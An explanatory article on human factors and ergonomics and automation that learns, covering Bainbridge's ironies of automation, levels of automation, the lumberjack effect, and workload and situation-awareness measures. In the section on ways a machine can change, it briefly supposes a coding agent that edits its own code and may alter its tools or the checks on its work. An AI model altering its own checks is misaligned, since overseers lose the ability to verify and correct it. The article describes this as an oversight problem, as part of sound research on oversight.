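# Human factors and ergonomics and automation that learns: can the field's methods cope?

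## The discipline, and what counts as automation that learns

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) is the discipline that fits machines, tasks and workplaces to the people who use them. *Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics (HFE)* (Graf, 2021) gives the official definition used by the International Ergonomics Association (IEA), the federation of the field's societies. Under that definition, HFE is the science of "interactions among humans and other elements of a system", and its practitioners apply that science to design to benefit both people's well-being and the system's performance. "Ergonomics" and "human factors" have mostly been two countries' names for the same discipline.

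The field prefers to change the environment, and selects or trains people to suit it where redesign is not possible (Dul, Bruder and colleagues, 2012, *A strategy for human factors/ergonomics*).

The profession is small. The American society, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), reports 3,500 members in 58 countries in *About HFES*. They work in universities, industry, government and military research centres, and consultancies. Most courses build on an earlier degree in another field, such as engineering, psychology, medicine or physical therapy. Practitioners write task analyses, which break a job down into its goals, its steps and the information each step needs. They design controls, alarms and displays, and run experiments, often in simulators, to see how people perform with different designs. They also write standards, and *HFES History* lists an American national standard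 for computer workstations among the society's products. AI is a recent addition to the field's institutional agenda. The International Ergonomics Association's *Newsbriefs* for July 2026 announced the first webinar of its technical committee on AI and work, scheduled for 23 September 2026.

### From the cockpit to the control room

The discipline took shape in the Second World War. In *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, Roscoe (1997) recounts the field's most often told story about itself. In 1943 the US Army asked Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist and lieutenant, why pilots of certain aircraft kept retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Chapanis saw that the two controls sat side by side and were nearly identical. In the C-47, where the controls were apart and worked differently, the mistake never happened. Mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to one control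 and a wedge to the other, and pilots of the modified aircraft stopped making the mistake.

After the war, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones did the same thing on a larger scale. They gathered pilots' accounts, by interview and in writing, of 460 errors in operating controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), and of 270 errors in reading instruments, which they analysed in the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). Such accounts don't provide error rates, and they come only from pilots who survived. Still, they showed that much of what investigators had called "pilot error" came from a mismatch between how designers assumed pilots worked and how they actually worked.

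According to Waterson (2011), K.F.H. Murrell coined the word "ergonomics" in 1949, and the group that a dozen researchers formed at the British Admiralty that July became the Ergonomics Research Society early in 1950. The American society held its founding meeting in Tulsa in September 1957.

Before computers, the field typically studied people with a hand on a control. de Winter and Hancock (2021), in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*, date the formal idea of supervisory control to work by Ferrell and Sheridan in 1967 on operating equipment in space. A signal to Mars and back takes about 20 minutes, so nobody on Earth can steer a vehicle there by hand. Instead, a person sets a target, a computer on site steers, and the person watches the displays and steps in now and then. The same arrangement later spread to cockpits, control rooms and cars. People must keep track of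 a process they are not running, diagnose its failures and take over when necessary, and de Winter and Hancock's review of the research finds that people are not naturally good at this.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong in that job. Most of its cases come from process plants and some from flight decks. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

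On this account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove him. But designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating trouble. Designers also leave the operator all the tasks they cannot think how to automate, an arbitrary collection to which nobody may have given much thought. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

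Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moving a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output goes smoothly to its target, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. The experienced operator has a finer sense of how much to adjust and when, but loses it after a long spell of only watching. They may then set the process swinging and be unable to tell whether the plant or their own adjustments are at fault. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions, and they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

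Knowledge also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they acquire a working understanding of a plant by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor who has to act at once has no time to do so. This state is now known in HFE as being out of the loop. *The Ironies of Automation*, on the consultant's site Human Factors 101, illustrates it with Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disengaged in mid-flight after a minor failure. The crew, who rarely flew by hand at that stage of a flight,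 lost control, and all 228 people on board died. A single crash cannot show how common the problem is.

Monitoring is no easier, since vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious and made the monitor's task impossible. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator is supposed to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer works faster than any person and takes more into account, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules.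 The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to see what that check is worth if human judgement was too weak for the decision in the first place.

Her remedies come with ironies of their own:

- Operators can keep their hand in with a spell of manual control each shift, or on a simulator. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies.
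- Written procedures cannot cover every case either. It is odd to drill people in following instructions and then keep them in the system to supply intelligence.
- Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Automation should therefore fail obviously.
- Where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even at some cost in efficiency.
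- The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge also discussed computer help that turns on and off with the operator's workload. In a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was in control. She cited a warning from a related study that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. She also discussed a proposal for displays that would adjust themselves to the operator's way of thinking, and remarked that nobody knew how confusing people would find changes they did not control. That remark is the closest the paper comes to the problem of automation that learns.

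*Ironies of Automation* reports no experiment of its own, and the studies it draws on have mixed results. In one pair, people did better by hand on a simple control task but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. The paper's standing comes from its argument, which later writers keep extending. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply it to the discipline itself and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. Mica Endsley adds five ironies of AI in the *Ergonomics* special issue *Automation, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2023).

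### Ways in which a machine can change

In Bainbridge's account, almost all the decay occurs in the person, while the controller follows the same rules year after year. A learned system's rules may change over time. Engineers make such a system by running a training procedure over data to set its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output for a given input. Systems differ greatly in what happens after training.

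The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* clearly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays as its designer left it, from "learning" AI, which adapts in the environment where it operates. The distinction matters to the FAA because it can judge a learned system's safety during design and validation, whereas a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the roadmap on the first point, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* highlights the passage on the second.

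Two categories are too few for HFE, so the table uses more. "Learning in use" means any change that a system's own operation causes without a new release. Such a change can be stored in different parts of the system. "Context" means the text and data that a model receives along with a request. An "agent" is a model that acts through software tools as well as answering.

| Kind | What changes | What sets the change off | Example |
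|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based adaptive automation | Who does the task; the rules stay fixed | A condition the designer wrote in advance | Automatic emergency braking in cars |
| Frozen model | Nothing inside the system | Nothing | The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X |
| Periodic update | The model, all at once | A release by the developer | Tesla's driver-assistance software |
| Learning in use, in the parameters | The numbers inside the model | The system's own operation | A home thermostat that revises its heating pattern after the occupants' adjustments |
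| Learning in use, in memory or context | Stored or supplied text; the parameters stay fixed | The system's own operation | A chat assistant that keeps notes on a user between conversations |
| Learning in use, in code or instructions | The program or standing orders that steer the agent | The agent's own edits | A coding agent that rewrites the instruction file it loads at the start of each session |

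The first row involves no learning. Emergency braking takes a task from the driver and gives it back, much as Chu and Rouse's computer did, and a driver could in principle learn the rule once and for all. The part that recognises a pedestrian may well be a learned model, but the rule for taking over is fixed. ACAS X, by contrast, involves learning but does not change in service. According to the FAA, its standards use weighted risk models produced by machine learning in place of algorithms that designers had built around scenarios.

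A frozen model's parameters stay the same, but its answers can still get worse if traffic, weather or the mix of patients drifts away from the training data. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists data drift among the things authorities should ask about after a system enters service, and names model updates as a separate sensitivity.

Updates change automation in steps. According to Human Factors 101, Tesla was selling a driving package in May 2020 with city driving to come as a later upgrade. The owner of such a car keeps the same seat and steering wheel while a release changes what the car does. Each release at least has a date, and somebody knows what went into it.

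Learning in use has no such date. Its last two forms also fit the FAA's pair of terms badly. A chat assistant with a memory has frozen parameters, so an engineer might call it learned. Yet what a user types on Monday can change how it behaves on Friday, so it is learning by the FAA's test of adapting in operation. Memory and instructions also overlap, since a stored note to run the tests before every change is both. An agent that can edit its own code goes further, since it may alter its tools or the checks on its work, after which the designer's description of the system may no longer be true.

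### Learning, opacity and non-determinism

People often use "AI" to mean a machine that changes, that nobody can understand and that behaves differently every time. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Here, learning means that a system changes over time, and opacity means that nobody can work out its rules from its design. The FAA observes that conventional safety assurance assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not extend readily to AI. This difficulty is just as great for a frozen network as for a changing one. A thermostat that displays its current schedule changes all the time but remains readable. The controllers in Bainbridge's plants were not opaque either, since an engineer could read the program. The operator's trouble was that it ran too fast to follow.

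Non-determinism means that the same input can give different outputs even when the system has not changed. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A developer can turn off the random draw, which makes the answers far more repeatable but does not make it easier to understand how the model produces them.

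The distinction affects how to test such a system. One trial of a non-deterministic system provides little evidence, so the tester has to repeat it and report a rate. Inspecting the design of an opaque system cannot replace trials. Of the three properties, only change makes a good result go out of date.

The supervisor has a harder time telling the properties apart. Suppose a maintenance scheduler that has always put urgent repairs first puts one last. The cause may be chance variation in the model's output, an unusual input to an unchanged model, or last night's update. The supervisor sees the same odd schedule in each case, but the right response is to run the scheduler again in the first, learn to recognise that kind of input in the second, and stop relying on last month's experience with the scheduler in the third.

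Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) developed most of its methods for machines that do not learn. Analysts describe a task as it is done with the current equipment, experimenters measure people using one version of a machine, and designers decide how much the machine should do (its level of automation) before anyone starts work. Specialists disagree about how much of this approach will remain useful, and a few doubt that the discipline itself will survive. Which of its methods need the machine to stay the same, and what happens to their results if it changes?

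## How the field divides work between people and automation

HFE calls the process of dividing work between people and machines function allocation. Designers usually do this early, before the machine is built. They break the system's purpose down into functions, such as noticing an approaching aircraft or choosing a new heading, and ask how well a person and a machine would each perform them. They then give each function to one or the other, or split it. Finally, they check whether the functions given to the person add up to a job that someone can do, and if not, they move functions back and forth until they do.

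### Fitts's list

The comparison between people and machines began with a list that Paul Fitts and colleagues published in a 1951 report on air traffic control. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the right fact after a long time, generalising from cases and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, doing many things at once, and holding information briefly and then erasing it completely. The field nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

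A designer can go down the two columns and give each function to the better performer. But the list doesn't show how much better that performer is, and the columns go out of date as machines improve. A control room designer needs to know how many faults an operator would miss on a night shift with twelve screens, and whether an automatic detector would miss fewer. Fitts's group recognized that such data were missing and called for research to collect them. Price, a reviewer of allocation methods, wrote in 1985 that the necessary data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies nuclear control rooms at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, quote that forecast in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and think it has held true.

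### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list also invites an all-or-nothing answer. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten ways of sharing a decision between a person and a computer. Later papers give the scale in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
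| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

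The steps between levels are not equal. If a distracted operator does not respond, the automation takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

The scale covers a single decision, but much of what automation does comes before or after the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divide the work into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different level.

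An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, has a high level of automation for gathering information, because it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by itself. Its level is also high for analysis, because it works out alone which aircraft are on a converging path and how soon they will meet. If one comes too close, the system gives the pilot a single instruction, such as to climb, which is level 4 for choosing an action. On most aircraft the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, which is level 1 for carrying it out. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly it, which raises the level of this last stage only.

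To use the model, a designer picks the stages to automate and a provisional level of automation for each. The designer then assesses how these choices would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, manual skill and readiness to check the machine, and adjusts the levels. In a second round, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

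Systems can be hard to classify. The collision-avoidance instruction counts as a suggestion on the scale, but pilots must follow it even if a controller tells them otherwise, so it is nearly an order. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe a similar problem with AI decision aids. Designers intend to support a decision but often end up automating it, which can leave the decision-maker a passive supervisor.

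Specialists can also fail to reproduce one another's classifications. In a 1998 simulator study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic plant scenarios by level of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) tried to reproduce that sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They calculated indexes from the number and duration of activations, with and without subtracting the operators' manual work. The indexes disagreed with each other, none matched the experts' sorting, and almost any classification was possible.

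### The lumberjack pattern

The main evidence on how more automation affects people is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, each experiment had to compare different degrees of automation of a task and measure performance on that task. It also had to measure either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness beforehand. The degree of automation combines the two parts of the 2000 model, so it increases with a higher level, a later stage or more stages.

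Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation, ranked them again by result, and compared the two orders using Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs of versions that come in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that come in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Three versions make three pairs. If performance improves at every step, tau is 3/3, or +1. If one pair is out of order, it is (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A value of −1 means the result gets worse at every step.

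| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Direction as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Up in 12, down in one, no relation in three |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | Down in five, up in one, no relation in three |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Down in six, up in two, no relation in four |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Down in five, up in two, no relation in four |

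Wickens calls the pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails. The averages measure how consistently a result moves in one direction, but not the size of the effect. The routine benefit is the most consistent finding. The workload result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the evidence has not become much clearer since. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on workload in partly automated cars as mixed.

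The team also found what looked like a boundary between automation that analyses the situation and automation that chooses the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Their explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and can take over. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a design rule.

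Slides for a 2021 National Academies event recommend automation that helps people diagnose a situation instead of making the decision for them, and a level of automation below the highest. They add that this reduces the benefits of automation as well as the harm when it fails. Help at the early stages also carries a risk. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes simulated air traffic control in which participants had both highlighting of aircraft in possible conflict and a higher degree of automation. They were worse at noticing a failure of the higher automation if the highlighting failed too, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to know where to look.

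Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. The other four used air traffic controllers, airline pilots and military personnel, some of whom had no experience of the task. Three of these four reported a result for situation awareness, and none found that it varied with automation. Accident records offer some evidence about professionals. Endsley, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation and work with it. These accidents show that experienced crews can have trouble with automation, but a list of accidents leaves out the flights that automation saved and cannot show how the risk changes from one level of automation to the next.

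### The pattern in nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the lumberjack pattern among professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). They used data from a 2002 experiment in which eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a plant's control room. The crews tested the plant's pressure-relief valves with the help of a computerised procedure system, which had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. During the test, a small control valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. A disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown then activated the relief valves again, and the crew had to close a different valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.

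Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. The crews' workload and their handling of the fault did not change. An experiment in France the same year, which Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed, had found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, and again performance did not visibly suffer when something failed. But its participants were mostly engineers working alone, and using the procedure system was optional. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and researchers searched the recordings for moments when the crew had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but after plant experts reviewed them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

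Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the 2019 paper was not a proper test. Their best point is that the lumberjack effect is about automation that stops working or gives wrong advice, whereas in this experiment a valve in the plant broke. A more capable procedure system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. But the two kinds of failure were not fully separate, because the stuck valve also kept the procedure system from going on to its next step. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation events to challenge narrow definitions of automation failure.

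The two sides also disagree about how situation awareness was measured. After each run, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts'. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that the meta-analysis had also accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as whether people noticed wrong advice.

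The experiment also had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and still found none on response time or task performance.

The experiment still has two weaknesses. It did not measure routine performance, so it left half of the trade-off untested. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect, although unfamiliarity with the new system or dislike of it could also produce such ratings.

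Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis included little evidence from real operators, and they call its application to real work an open question, which seems right. The trade-off has fair support for novices on simple tasks, but nobody has enough data on experienced crews to tell a designer how much a given level of automation will worsen performance after a failure.

Generative AI carries out all four stages at once, on almost any subject, for people with no training in using it. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) leave open whether the lumberjack effect will persist, intensify or take another form under these conditions. They also describe the classical findings as coming only from trained operators, but many of those operators were students with a few hours' practice.

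### Adaptive automation

In most of this research, the designer picks a level of automation and the system stays at that level. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected problems to this practice. Adaptive automation, the field's earlier answer, shifts tasks between person and machine during work as conditions change.

A designer must choose what triggers the shift. The simplest trigger is an event, such as an obstacle coming too close to a car. An event is easy to detect but doesn't show whether the operator needs help. The computer can instead track the operator's performance and step in if errors or delays pass a limit. It can also count the tasks still waiting, as in the 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse. With a performance trigger, though, help comes only after the operator has begun to make errors or fall behind.

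Physiological measures might give earlier warning. Researchers have used heart rate, pupil size and brain waves for this. One index of engagement comes from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Here beta is the strength of the fast brain waves associated with alert mental activity, and alpha and theta are the strengths of two slower kinds. The computer can hand a task back when the index falls, to keep the person involved, and take it over again when the index climbs. These signals are noisy and vary widely between people, so designers usually have to calibrate the system for each user.

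All of these systems adapt by a fixed rule, *a = f(s)*, where *s* is the current events, performance and physiological readings, and *a* is the division of tasks. The designer writes *f* once, and calibration sets some of its numbers before work begins. After that, *s* changes from minute to minute, but the same *s* always produces the same *a*. An operator can learn such a rule, and a tester can try each of its branches. If Chu and Rouse's computer had been able to learn when to take over, *f* itself would have changed, and the computer might have stepped in at three waiting tasks in March but at five in June.

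Even when a fixed rule governs each handover, people can lose track of who is doing what. Some designers let the operator make the switch, which avoids surprises but adds a task just when the operator is busiest. The US Army is still studying the problem. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) examined how handoffs and the transparency of the automation affect pilots' workload, situation awareness and trust in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*.

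### The substitution objection

These function allocation methods all assume that work consists of separable parts, so that a designer can move one part from a person to a machine and leave the rest unchanged. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this assumption in their 2002 paper "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?", arguing that automating a task changes the work around it. Others in the field call the assumption the substitution myth.

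An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, gives the nurse new tasks. Instead of counting drops and adjusting a clamp, the nurse has to program a rate, check the units, answer alarms and notice if the pump is working correctly but at the wrong setting. Comparing how well the nurse and the pump regulate the flow would miss these tasks, as would analysing the nurse's work before the pump is introduced. Naikar and colleagues, in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), cite Dekker and Woods's point that dividing work by what people and machines each do best tends to produce the leftover tasks and long spells of monitoring that Bainbridge had criticised.

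Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed the four-stage model, accept part of this. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so their method judges each choice by its effects on the operator. They still think designers can predict much of that change from the stage and level of automation, which Dekker and Woods doubt.

Levels of automation are usually defended on practical grounds. David Kaber, an engineer who has run many of the experiments on levels, argued that they are useful when designers have to choose between options, and that the field should not discard them without a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, thought that simplifying the trade-off model in some places and elaborating it in others could address Kaber's own worries about the usefulness of levels.

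Jamieson and Skraaning reply that having no alternative is a poor reason to trust a weak predictor, and point to industries that tried levels of automation and gave them up. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation by level, but dropped the ranking after pilots had used it for a while, because the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features can be on in almost any combination. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody did. The engineering standards body SAE, however, has adopted a six-level scale for driving automation. The scale leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both take over part of the steering or speed control.

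The practical defence of levels holds when they are used as a vocabulary. A hospital choosing between software that displays a diagnosis and software that also orders the treatment can describe the difference well using stages and levels. But the evidence does not let the hospital predict from the level how well its doctors will cope when the software is wrong. The scale also leaves out some design choices. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. Two control rooms could have the same level at all four stages and still differ on both points.

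## How the field measures workload and situation awareness

The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from experiments that measured workload and situation awareness, and the dispute over the nuclear control room was partly about whether the researchers had measured awareness at all. Nobody can observe either directly. An experimenter can count an air traffic controller's errors, but has to infer how close the controller was to the limit of their mental capacity, or how much they knew about the traffic.

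Researchers can't judge workload from task performance alone, because people can keep performing well by trying harder. Pilots may land equally well with two cockpit designs even though one leaves them no spare capacity to handle an engine fire. HFE therefore relies on three other kinds of evidence: people's own ratings of their workload, their performance on a second task, and signals from the body.

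### The NASA Task Load Index

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) at the agency's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. NASA now calls it the gold standard for measuring workload by self-report. An earlier version had nine scales. According to NASA's manual for the computerised version, the developers dropped those that proved irrelevant to workload, such as fatigue, and merged others that overlapped.

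Six scales remain, three about the demands of the task and three about how the person got on with it. After the task, the person marks each scale on a line with 20 steps, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The person also compares the scales in all 15 possible pairs and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5.

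| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 70 | 4 | 280 |
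| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 990 |

The overall score is the sum of the last column divided by the sum of the weights, 990/15 = 66. The plain average of the six ratings is 310/6, or about 52. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which this person never picked. Its rating has zero weight in the overall score but lowers the plain average.

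The weights are there because people disagree about what workload is. Some feel that a task was light if they did it well, while others judge by time pressure, however well they did. Tasks also differ in what makes them hard. The manual allows an experimenter to reuse one set of weights across versions of a task, as NASA did when it varied the time pressure and difficulty of finding a target, but warns against using those weights for a memory task.

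*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) finds that researchers often leave out the weights, and *Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes the unweighted version as common practice, since the paired comparisons take time and their benefit is unclear. The same answers can produce a score of 66 or 52 depending on the version, so readers need to know which one each study used before comparing scores.

The questionnaire has other practical problems. The performance scale runs from good to poor while the rest run from low to high, and according to the manual, this order has confused people. A single rating also has to cover a whole task. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) points out that the person has to combine many memories to produce it, and that brief peaks can count for too much. A recording can help. In simulations of helicopter flight and supervisory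 control, NASA's researchers lost little information when people gave their ratings afterwards while watching a replay.

These measurements all come after someone has done the work. *Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulated agents to forecast questionnaire scores before anyone attempts the task. Designers could then compare layouts earlier, but the forecasts cannot be a better guide to workload than the questionnaire itself.

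### Second tasks and signals from the body

Researchers can measure spare capacity by adding a second task. In a typical setup described by Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, a person in a driving simulator hears a beep every four to eight seconds and presses a button as fast as possible. If driving takes up more capacity, less is left for the beeps and reactions slow down, even while the car stays in its lane. Reaction time also has a true zero, so 600 milliseconds is twice 300, whereas nobody knows whether a TLX score of 60 means twice the workload of 30.

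It is hard to tell what slowed a driver's reactions to the beeps. If reactions slow on bends, the cause may be the mental work of following the curve or that the driver's hands are busy with the wheel. Drivers can also decide to give the beeps more or less attention. And the beeps may not compete with the main task at all. Under multiple resource theory, people have separate pools of capacity for different kinds of processing, such as seeing and hearing, so a spoken task might interfere with the beeps far more than an equally hard visual one.

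Physiological measures don't interrupt the work. Researchers record the heart, eye and brain signals that adaptive automation uses as triggers, as well as the skin's electrical conductivity and the flow and oxygen content of blood in the brain. A common sign of high workload is low heart rate variability, which means the intervals between beats are more even. But physical activity and emotional stress also change the heart's rhythm, and the pupil responds to light. Fitness and health affect heart rate too, so researchers usually look at the change from a resting baseline.

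### Workload measures that barely agree

If workload is one quantity, these methods should produce similar results. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) ran the best-known test of this, reported in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*. They had 150 people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios, watching for threats, for changes on a display, or for both at once. They recorded the participants' brain waves, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heart activity and eye movements, and collected workload ratings.

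Several of the measures responded to differences between scenarios. For example, the length of time the eyes rested on one point distinguished one task from two. Each measure was also reliable, giving consistent results for the same person. But the team did not find a general workload factor, a single underlying quantity that would make the measures rise and fall together from person to person.

The physiological indexes that respond to workload also vary with the setting. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock cite four simulation studies, in settings that included nuclear plant control and unmanned vehicles. Making the task harder always raised people's workload ratings and at least one physiological index, but the indexes that responded differed from study to study. Some demanding tasks increased heart rate variability, which usually falls as workload rises.

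Poor measurement could explain some of the disagreement between workload measures, since sensors pick up noise and many studies are small. Some studies find agreement, especially when they follow the same person through easier and harder periods instead of comparing one person with another. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock accept all this but doubt that better instruments would make the measures agree, because a conscious judgement of difficulty, a bodily response and a decision about where to direct attention are different things.

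They also compared TLX scores with performance on ten attention-demanding tasks, using samples of 101 to 342 people. People who reported a higher workload performed significantly worse on only four of the ten. This may be partly because of how the index combines ratings. On a 36-minute watch-keeping task with 187 people, those who rated their own performance as poor tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.37), but those who reported more effort tended to do better (+0.24). Both ratings raise the overall score, so their opposing correlations partly cancelled out, and the overall score correlated with performance at only −0.12.

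The TLX can therefore help a designer compare two displays when the same people use both, but it gives little basis for predicting which of two operators will make a mistake. The 2015 team gave a similar warning about applying workload measures to individual operators.

### Three levels of situation awareness

The standard account of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, who divides it into three levels. An air traffic controller must perceive the aircraft and their heights and speeds (level 1), understand what these mean, such as that one flight has strayed from its clearance (level 2), and project what will happen next, such as two flights coming too close (level 3). A controller can succeed at one level and still fail at the next.

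Endsley also devised the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). For an air traffic controller it would work as follows:

1. An analyst asks experienced controllers about their goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision needs. To keep aircraft apart, a controller must decide whether two flights are in conflict, and for this needs their heights, headings and speeds.
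2. The analyst turns these needs into questions at all three levels. "How high is this flight?" tests perception, "Which flights are off their cleared route?" tests comprehension, and "Which pairs will be too close in five minutes if nobody acts?" tests projection.
3. The controller works in a simulator. At a moment that the controller cannot predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the screens. The controller answers a set of questions, and the simulation resumes.
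4. The experimenter scores each answer against the true state of the simulation at the freeze. Where the simulator's record does not settle the answer, experts who can see the whole situation supply it.

If the simulator has a flight at 9,000 feet and the experimenter allows an error of 500 feet, an answer of 9,300 is right and 10,000 is wrong. If the controllers get 80% of the perception questions right but only 30% of the projection questions, the display probably shows the current traffic well and its future path badly. Averaging all the questions would hide this difference, so experimenters normally report each level or question separately.

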